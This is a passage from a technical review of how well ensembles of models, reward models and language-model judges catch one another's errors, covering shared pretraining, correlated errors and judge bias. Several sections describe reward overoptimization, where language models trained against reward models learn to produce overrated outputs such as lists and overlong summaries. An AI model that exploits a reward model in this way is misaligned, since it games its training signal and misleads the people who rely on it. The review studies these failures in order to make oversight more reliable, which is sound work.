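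Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that two networks that select each other's training examples increasingly agree as training continues. The method then works much like a single network that selects its own examples, and if one network accepts a wrong label, the other probably will too. They tried to prevent this by having the networks select only from examples on which their predictions still differed. They aimed to train accurate networks despite wrong labels, so they didn't measure how well the final networks could check each other. But separate weights alone don't make two networks independent checkers if they select each other's training data.

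A combined loss can increase disagreement between members, and imitation can reduce it, without changing the ensemble's error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two independently trained members output 11 and 13. Their average is 12, which is wrong by 2. Members trained with a combined loss could output 2 and 22, which increases their variance a hundredfold without adding any information about the error. Members trained by imitation could output 11.7 and 12.3, which removes most of the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check. The average is still 12 in both cases.

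## Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Pretraining gives a language model most of its knowledge and costs far more than fine-tuning, which adapts the model to one task with much less data. Developers therefore usually build an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model. The copies can have separate weights, losses and targets, but they may remain similar to the pretrained model after fine-tuning.

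The main test case is the reward model, which scores a language model's answers. To make one, a developer replaces a language model's final layer with a layer that outputs a single number, then fine-tunes the network on pairs of answers that people have compared. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

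A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

### Why the copies stay similar

Fine-tuning usually takes small steps and makes few passes over the data, so the weights don't change much. Suppose two members start from the same weights $w$, and fine-tuning changes these by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. For small changes, the difference between their outputs is approximately

$$f_1(x) - f_2(x) \approx \nabla f(x; w)\cdot(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

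The gradient $\nabla f(x; w)$ measures how much each weight affects the output on input $x$, and it depends only on the pretrained model. If two answers have the same gradient, the members disagree about both equally. So if one contains a factual mistake that the pretrained model doesn't represent, disagreement won't distinguish that answer from the other. Heads on a frozen trunk have a similar but stricter limit, because fine-tuning every layer can eventually create new features.

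The earlier model of shared and member-specific error needs one more term to describe this. For a member fine-tuned from pretrained model $p$ in run $j$, let

$$e_{pj} = c + g_p + u_{pj},$$

where $c$ is common to all members, $g_p$ comes from the pretrained model and $u_{pj}$ comes from the fine-tuning run. Suppose these are independent, with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 1. Five members then give:

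| | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One pretrained model | 4 + 4 + 0.2 = 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Five pretrained models | 4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 5 | 4 |

When all members are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, $g_p$ becomes part of their shared error. This ensemble is less accurate, yet its members disagree only a fifth as much. Neither ensemble's disagreement reflects $c$.

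### Weak signals from fine-tuned reward models

Gleave and Irving's negative results, described in the first section, came from two tests. To test labelling, they gave a 417-million-parameter model a pool of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one the members disagreed about most, until it had 4,096 labels.

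On its own, the lack of a significant gain over random choice is only weak evidence about disagreement, because people's preferences between summaries are noisy. Even with the full training set, a reward model of this size predicted only 62% of them. Random choice would also be hard to beat if most comparisons were about equally informative.

Gleave and Irving therefore removed the noise from the error measure. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of the labels, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the first model's probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Training each member on a random half of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving call the correlation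 moderate in one place and weak in others, but it was better than chance.

Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might be enough, which looks optimistic. If outputs follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three members is typically off by 100% of its true value, and one estimated from 42 members by only 22%. Some of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.36 probably came from measuring the variance more precisely. Adding more members would gain little from further precision and can't reveal the error in $g_p$.

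The test may also have been too easy, because a reward model supplied the correct answers. An ensemble trained to imitate another neural network might not have the same gaps as one judged against people.

### Reward models with separate pretraining

Testing the effect of shared pretraining requires several pretrained models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text they learned from. Each was fine-tuned five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

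On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they correctly predicted 71.4% of preferences between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when a reward model was used to choose the best of many answers, because it then tends to choose answers that it overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models score the chosen answers. The last column below, calculated from their published averages, gives the share of the overrating that a model with different pretraining exposes but a model with the same pretraining does not.

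| Task and size | Score from the model that chose | Score from same pretraining | Score from different pretraining | Overrating hidden by shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 52% |
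| Helpfulness, 3B | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 41% |

These figures are for the best of 64 summaries and the best of 32 dialogue answers. They are the most direct evidence that shared pretraining hides errors, because the two kinds of checker had the same architecture, the same preference data and nearly the same accuracy. The hidden share was smaller in larger models for both tasks. Three sizes are too few to show whether this continues in today's largest models, which have far more than 3 billion parameters. The true overrating is probably larger than the table implies, since models with different pretraining can still overrate the same answers.

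The models' choices show the same pattern. At the largest size, two reward models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining. At the smallest size, the figures were 59% and 30%. Not all of the extra disagreement between models with different pretraining is useful, because two models can choose different summaries that are equally good.

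#### Averaging compared with penalizing disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an ensemble and used it to choose answers. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model. For the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rates were:

| | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
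|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, average score | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| TL;DR, average minus spread | – | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpfulness, average score | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Helpfulness, average minus spread | – | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Separate pretraining helped, but subtracting one standard deviation from the average score did not. At this size, the benefit came from averaging out errors rather than from penalizing disagreement. With the smallest TL;DR models, the subtraction did slightly better than plain averaging. One standard deviation may have been too large a penalty in the other cases, so these results don't rule out that disagreement was informative.

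The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, as the judge. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately still had significantly higher win rates for summaries than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, but the difference was not significant for dialogue.

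Training a language model to maximize the reward widened the gap. Such training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, reducing that penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with the same pretraining, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining. During training on summaries, the reward models also increasingly disagreed about how to rank the language model's outputs, especially if their pretraining differed. Disagreement therefore gave some warning that the outputs were becoming less like the reward models' training data.

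#### Errors that every member shared

Some errors survived separate pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at how the language model's outputs changed when it trained against an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models or against one of its members:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data, it was about 8% for preferred and rejected answers alike.
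- Reddit summaries became twice as long with the ensemble, and the passages they copied from the post also doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like this long.
- News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. This is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes, and ensembles of either kind brought little improvement on this task.

In the notation above, these errors belong to $c$, so changing the pretraining seed can't remove them. The reward models still shared their preference data, architecture and source of pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the language model toward outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A later section covers deliberate search for such outputs, which is a harder test.

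### A more favourable result

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported much better results from copies of one pretrained model. The five ensemble members differed only in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of their training data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, labeled the training data and judged the results. In some experiments, 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

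The ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. When some training labels were wrong, choosing by the average score eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Choosing by each answer's lowest score, or by its average minus a multiple of the variance, prevented this. Final scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model when some labels were wrong, and about 30% higher when none were. In reinforcement learning, these two methods needed only a small penalty on movement away from the original language model, while a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers considerably worse.

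Here disagreement itself was useful, even though all the members shared their pretraining. Several differences between the studies could explain why:

- Kind of error. Randomly flipped labels don't favour long answers or lists, so they are less likely than human habits to push every member in the same direction.
- Amount of search. Among 12,500 answers, there is a much better chance of finding one that a single member wildly overrates, which is the kind of error that cautious scoring stops. Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64.
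- Model size. Most of the favourable results come from reward models with 44 million parameters, and cautious scoring also did relatively well with the smallest models in *Helping or Herding?*

No experiment has separated these explanations here, but human preferences are closer to what is used in practice than random label noise is. The favourable result shows that fine-tuned copies can expose one another's individual errors, but not that they can expose a preference they all learned from people.

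### Reward heads and low-rank adapters

Newer work mostly looks for cheaper ways to build members from one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reported that three linear heads on one reward model already did better than a single reward model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) give members more freedom than separate heads do. The developer freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction for each member $j$, so that its weights become

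$$W + B_jA_j,$$

where $B_j$ and $A_j$ are thin matrices with few entries. Members can therefore process an input differently from the early layers on. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that adapter ensembles countered reward hacking better than linear heads did.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods on how well their uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones. The methods were 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight sets of adapters, 20 dropout masks, and a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty. The language models were either Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models, which are versions of Qwen 3 already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods ran only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

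Each method gave every answer an interval, the average score plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two answers didn't overlap. With $T$ right and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $CT$ and $CF$ were confident, the ranking score was

$$\frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

If $\alpha$ were zero and overlapping intervals served as the warning, the ranking score would be the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the score also rises with accuracy. Suppose a method detects 50% of errors and has a 20% false-alarm rate. Its score is 0.48 if it predicts 80% of preferences correctly and 0.60 if it predicts 90% correctly, although the warning is no better. A higher ranking score therefore doesn't prove better error detection.

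The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when trained on one of the three preference datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that froze the language model did worse than adapters and dropout with ordinary Qwen 3 models, but those methods did much better with Skywork models. This fits the argument about shared features, since a head can use only what the frozen model represents.

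Despite the improvement, every member built on a Skywork model can inherit any systematic mistake in the 26 million preference pairs, and the benchmark may not reveal it. *RewardUQ* compared ways of sharing a pretrained model but included no ensemble of separately pretrained models, so it doesn't measure the harm from sharing. It also didn't use the uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning, which would push the language model toward answers that the members overrate.

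#### Disagreement about the level of the scores

The offsets described earlier, which leave rankings unchanged, can also make an ensemble of reward models seem less confident than it is. The training loss doesn't penalize them, because it depends only on differences between scores. Suppose three heads score one answer 5, 6 and 7, and another 4, 5 and 6. All three prefer the first answer by one point. But the intervals two standard deviations either side of the mean run from 4 to 8 and from 3 to 7, so they overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident.

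*RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls the sum towards zero and removes most of the offset. Gleave and Irving avoided the offset by measuring the variance of the predicted preferences, in which the constants cancel.

### Predicting accuracy on new data

Shared pretraining doesn't always ruin agreement as a signal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether agreement between fine-tuned models can predict their accuracy on a new kind of data without labels. The method relies on a regularity found in many datasets. If one plots models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points lie close to a line:

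$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, helps to straighten the line. Finding $a$ and $b$ this way would require labels for the new data. But in sufficiently diverse ensembles, the rates at which pairs of models agree lie on almost the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. A developer can fit the line to the agreement rates, then use it to convert each model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for new data.

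The study fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model and varied one source of randomness at a time. The average errors of the accuracy estimates, as a percentage of the true value, were:

| What differed between the copies | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
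| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Random 10% of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

If the true accuracy on the photographs were 70%, an average error would be about 10 percentage points with random final layers and 26 with reordered data. In the last two rows, the copies were less accurate on new data than on familiar data but agreed nearly as often, so their agreement would have given false reassurance. The source of randomness mattered less for networks trained from scratch for many more passes over the data.

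Heads on a frozen trunk end up with the same weights if training continues long enough, so it is surprising that the final layer matters most. This is probably because light fine-tuning stops well before then. Suppose a head computes $v_1z_1 + v_2z_2$ from two features, and $z_2$ is zero throughout the training data. Training then adjusts $v_1$ but leaves $v_2$ at its starting value. Two heads that both learn $v_1 = 2$ but start with $v_2 = 1$ and $v_2 = -1$ give the same outputs on familiar data. On a new input with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 3$, they output 5 and −1. Heads that start with the same $v_2$ would agree on the new input too, whatever the order of their training data.

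These results don't contradict those of Gleave and Irving, whose ensemble members also had random final layers. As with the label-free error estimates described earlier, the total amount of disagreement can match the error rate even if much of it falls on inputs that were answered correctly. A developer could use this method to learn that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% on a new kind of data and still not know which 30% of answers to check.

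### Repeated samples from one model

In the extreme case, every member of the ensemble is the same model. Language models choose words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Many error detectors treat consistent answers as a sign of correctness, but all the answers come from the same weights, so they share any errors from pretraining and fine-tuning.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeated sampling can't expose. They took each model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more, using a setting that moderately favours likely words. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. To check this, they used a language model to test whether each answer implied the others. If each sampled answer repeats the error with probability 0.8, all 15 do so only 3.5% of the time. If the probability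 is 0.99, all 15 do so 86% of the time. Most self-consistent errors are therefore ones to which the model gives almost all its probability.

On science and trivia questions, larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, suppose a small model makes 1,000 inconsistent errors, a larger one makes 400, and each makes 300 self-consistent errors. Resampling would expose 77% of the small model's errors but only 57% of the larger one's. The larger model's consistent answers could still be more reliable, because more of them would be right.

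#### How detectors fare

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and then added information from a second model. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, had these ranges across models and datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meanings among samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
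| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe that also uses a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The failure in the first row follows almost entirely from the definition. The samples for a self-consistent error don't vary, so at best the error ties with a right answer. If the samples for 92% of right answers don't vary either, the AUROC is 0.46. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require those detectors to fail. Their lower scores suggest that a model often has little internal sign that a self-consistent error is wrong.

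A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Unlike disagreement, this method needs labelled answers. Tan and colleagues trained the probes in the table on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test questions. The probes did worse on self-consistent errors when trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse.

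#### What a second model adds

A second model can help because it might not make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. The Llama model is five times larger, so some of the low overlap is probably due to its greater knowledge rather than to independent errors.

To use a second model, Tan and colleagues had it read the first model's answer, trained another probe on its activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This takes one pass through the second model, whereas comparing sampled answers would require many. For Qwen2.5 7B on self-consistent errors in science, the first probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. The results with different second models were:

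| Second model | Second probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

At both sizes, a second model from another family added slightly more than one from the same family, but size made a bigger difference. A much larger model from the same family (Qwen) did better than a small one from another family (Llama), and the best weighting for the larger model gave no weight to the first model's probe. For this one answering model and dataset, having a more knowledgeable second model therefore helped more than having one from a different family.

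## Language models from different developers as checks on one another

Each company pretrains its language models with its own code, selection of text and training methods, so models from different companies might make more independent errors than copies of one pretrained model. But the companies all train on much of the same public internet, and some also train on answers from another company's model.

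### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly using recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. The averages were:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
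|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly all pairs of models exceeded the chance level. This level is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. It is also calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen, which can make unrelated models look similar.

The detection rate depends on both the 60% figure and how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. Disagreement then misses 30% of the first model's errors and detects 70%. If the models matched only as often as chance predicts, disagreement would detect 83%.

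Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a pair's characteristics affect this overlap. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 13.5. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture 7.6, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy. Much of the variation between pairs remained unexplained. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Two models from different companies may therefore not have been developed separately.

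Faulty reference answers could explain part of the effect of accuracy on error correlation, because they make the errors of good models look more correlated. Suppose two models err independently on four-option questions, choosing wrong options at random, and 2% of the test's reference answers are wrong. When both models are marked wrong, they will have given the same answer 35% of the time if each errs on 40% of questions, and 68% of the time if each errs on 10%. The regression can't distinguish this effect from accurate models acquiring the same misconceptions.

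Goel and colleagues found a similar trend using CAPA, which measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies predict. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other on two benchmarks, and also within individual subject categories. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it seemed to persist in models with a different architecture, Mamba. The models came from the same HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence. Faulty reference answers could also affect both.

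### Judging models that make similar mistakes

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. A judge without an answer key may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using a judge's own answers as the answer key. For example, suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of questions, the other model is wrong on 30%, and both are wrong on 15%, giving the same wrong answer on 12%. Both are then right on 65%. The judge would mark 65% + 12% = 77% of the other model's answers correct, although its true accuracy is 70%. In the leaderboard data, judges generally overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

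Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic setup where nine judges used their own knowledge to decide whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, since more accurate models should get higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

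Qwen2.5 72B, acting as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Judges also favored similar models from outside their own family, so using a judge from another company doesn't remove the preference. These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

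### Nine judges worth about two independent votes

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs. For each pair, 100 people chose a label, and the most common one counted as the right answer.

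The models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items. A majority vote was right on 72.0%, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each model's error patterns but made the errors independent across models, the vote would have been right on about 94%. The correlation between the models' errors reduced the effective number of members to 2.18.

But the panel's disagreement still carried information about which items the vote got wrong. Kohli's published results imply the following:

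| Split of the nine votes | Items | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 21% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 37% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 35% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 53% |
| Votes for all three labels | 111 | 46% |

The vote was right on 290 of 319 items (90.9%) when the models were unanimous, but on only 63.1% of the rest. Flagging every item on which any model dissented would catch 251 of the vote's 280 errors (90%), but would also flag 60% of its right answers. Flagging only items on which at least two models dissented would catch 76% of the errors and flag 40% of the right answers.

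Unanimous answers are still wrong 9% of the time, far more than the 0.01% expected if errors were independent. An evaluator who calculated a unanimous panel's reliability from its members' accuracy would therefore be far too confident.

#### Choosing a partner by developer

The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60, which implies that Gemini was also wrong on 74% of Claude's errors. Between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout it was 0.16, which implies that Llama was also wrong on 44% of Gemini's errors. All these models had similar accuracy. A developer choosing a checker would learn more from counting how often both models are wrong on a labelled sample than from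 knowing which companies made them.

Keeping only the most accurate model from each company lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Kohli suggests that the best models make most of their errors on the same hard items. Asking all nine models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, and made the vote less accurate.

#### Ambiguous items

The human majority label isn't always clearly correct. If people split almost evenly between two readings and all the models choose the less popular one, they will all be marked wrong. All nine models missed the reference label on 51 items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen that label. Only 5 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people agreed most.

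Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. With three groups, this explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the vote's simulated and actual accuracy, and using ten groups raised that to 13.5%. A related test shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any connection between models except their tendency to err in the same groups. The shuffling reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06.

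These controls don't fully answer the objection. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on two items, and every model chooses the majority reading of one and the minority reading of the other. Both items belong to the same difficulty group, so the test result points to a cause other than difficulty, even though all the models' answers may be reasonable.

Removing the most ambiguous items reduced the correlation by about a quarter. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was 2.67, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30. On RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two answers and the labels didn't depend on a vote, the effective number was 1.99. Those labels can still be wrong, and because the panel's vote differed from only 7% of them, a few wrong labels could account for much of the correlation. But ambiguity alone is unlikely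 to explain why the panel was worth only about two votes in both tests.

Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. The models' correlation was almost five times as high. Kohli drew each human label independently from the recorded answers, so the human correlation comes entirely from some items being harder or more ambiguous for people than others.

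#### Forecasts

The reference can cause an even larger problem in forecasting studies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

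Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. This makes errors correlate even if the models share no bias. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and each model's forecast is 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of every model's error, and the noise contributes only 0.01. The correlation between two models' errors is therefore 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, even though their mistakes about the probabilities are independent.

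All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared error than the 0.77 figure. That figure gives little indication of whether disagreement would detect such mistakes.

### When voting fails but someone is right

A majority vote is right only if most models are right, but one model that differs from the answer being checked is enough for a warning. A benchmark of Colombian law shows how much these two requirements can differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed.

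Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 90.5%. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98%, even though the average model scored 75%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't report what this figure would be by chance, which would depend on how many models failed each question.

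The counts also show how well the other 14 models could check Gemini. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. The models might have chosen different wrong answers on some of those five, so two of the counts are ranges:

| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others matched Gemini | 95 | 0–5 |
| At least one differed | 181 | 24–29 |

A rule that flags Gemini's answer whenever any other model disagrees would catch at least 83% of Gemini's errors. But it would also flag 66% of Gemini's correct answers, and only about one in eight flagged answers would be wrong. A law firm using this rule would have to check more than two-thirds of Gemini's answers.

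The five joint failures may not all be real errors. Manrique and colleagues judged one question ambiguous and another dependent on contested legal doctrine. A third referred to a document that the models hadn't received. The right answers to the other two were "both" or "none", and models often choose a specific option instead. Like Chen's corrected count of joint failures, these details make a large common blind spot seem less likely.

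Manrique and colleagues also found that the most accurate models gave similar answers regardless of developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured similarity as the share of questions on which two models chose the same option, whether right or wrong. Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so this result doesn't show that their errors are especially similar.

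### Differences between estimates

Disagreement can be a better sign of error when people need the difference between two quantities instead of the quantities themselves. Zerhoudi (2026) tested this in *Wrong Together* with language models that simulated survey respondents. Six models from four families answered 60 questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys and counted an estimate as invalid if it was wrong by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. The AUROC excluded estimates that were too uncertain to classify.

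Disagreement between models predicted invalid estimates of the difference between two countries with an AUROC of 0.87. For estimates of the share of people in one country who chose an answer, the AUROC was only 0.71. On 24 held-out questions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.73.

Zerhoudi's explanation starts by splitting the error of model $s$ in country $c$, for a given answer to a given question, into

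$$e_{s,c} = a + p_c + m_{s,c}.$$

The first part, $a$, is the same for every model and country. The second, $p_c$, is the same for every model but varies by country, and $m_{s,c}$ is specific to the model. For countries A and B, the error in the estimated difference is

$$e_{s,A} - e_{s,B} = (p_A - p_B) + (m_{s,A} - m_{s,B}).$$

Suppose 40% of people in one country and 30% in another support a policy, but every model estimates 60% and 50%. Each estimate is 20 points too high, and comparing the models doesn't reveal the error because they all agree. The estimated difference of 10 points between the countries is still correct.

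In these data, the models shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. Taking differences between countries removes the constant part. If the remaining errors in different countries are unrelated, this lowers the shared portion of the variance from 58% to about a third, so disagreement between models would reflect a larger share of the error that is left.

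One test supported part of this account. Zerhoudi used human answers from seven countries to estimate the constant bias for each question, then subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but disagreement did not change.

But removing the constant bias didn't help disagreement identify the remaining invalid estimates, since the AUROC went from 0.72 to 0.71. If cancelling that bias were the main reason disagreement worked better on differences, removing it from single-country estimates should have helped too. The bias estimates from seven countries were imperfect, which may have hidden an improvement. Alternatively, something else may make errors in differences easier to predict.

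The validity test may have made disagreement look like a somewhat better sign of error than it is, because the test allowed for random variation in the models' simulated answers, which also affects disagreement. When Zerhoudi allowed only for uncertainty in the human surveys, the AUROC fell to 0.78 for differences and 0.63 for single countries.

Using several models helped. For five of the six models, the variation among a model's own samples barely predicted its errors in differences, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement between models had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. However, pooling the sampling variation of all six models worked just as well, so the benefit didn't depend on comparing their answers directly.

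Disagreement was modestly useful for deciding which estimates to check first, but estimates with little disagreement were still often invalid. Sending the 20% of differences with the most disagreement to human researchers would lower the share of invalid estimates from 63.7% to 54.8% among the rest. These percentages exclude the roughly half of all estimates that couldn't be classified from the data.

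### Scoring another model's answer

Comparing two language models' answers normally requires both models to write one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a faster method, in which a second model only reads the first one's answer. Language models process text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the answer to question $x$ consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and the second model gives token $y_t$ probability $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ after reading the earlier ones, its cross-model perplexity is

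$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

High perplexity means the second model would have been unlikely to write the first model's answer. If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the perplexity is 10. If both probabilities were 0.5, it would be 2. Cross-model entropy instead averages the second model's uncertainty about the next token, whichever token the first model chose. Neither measure needs labelled answers.

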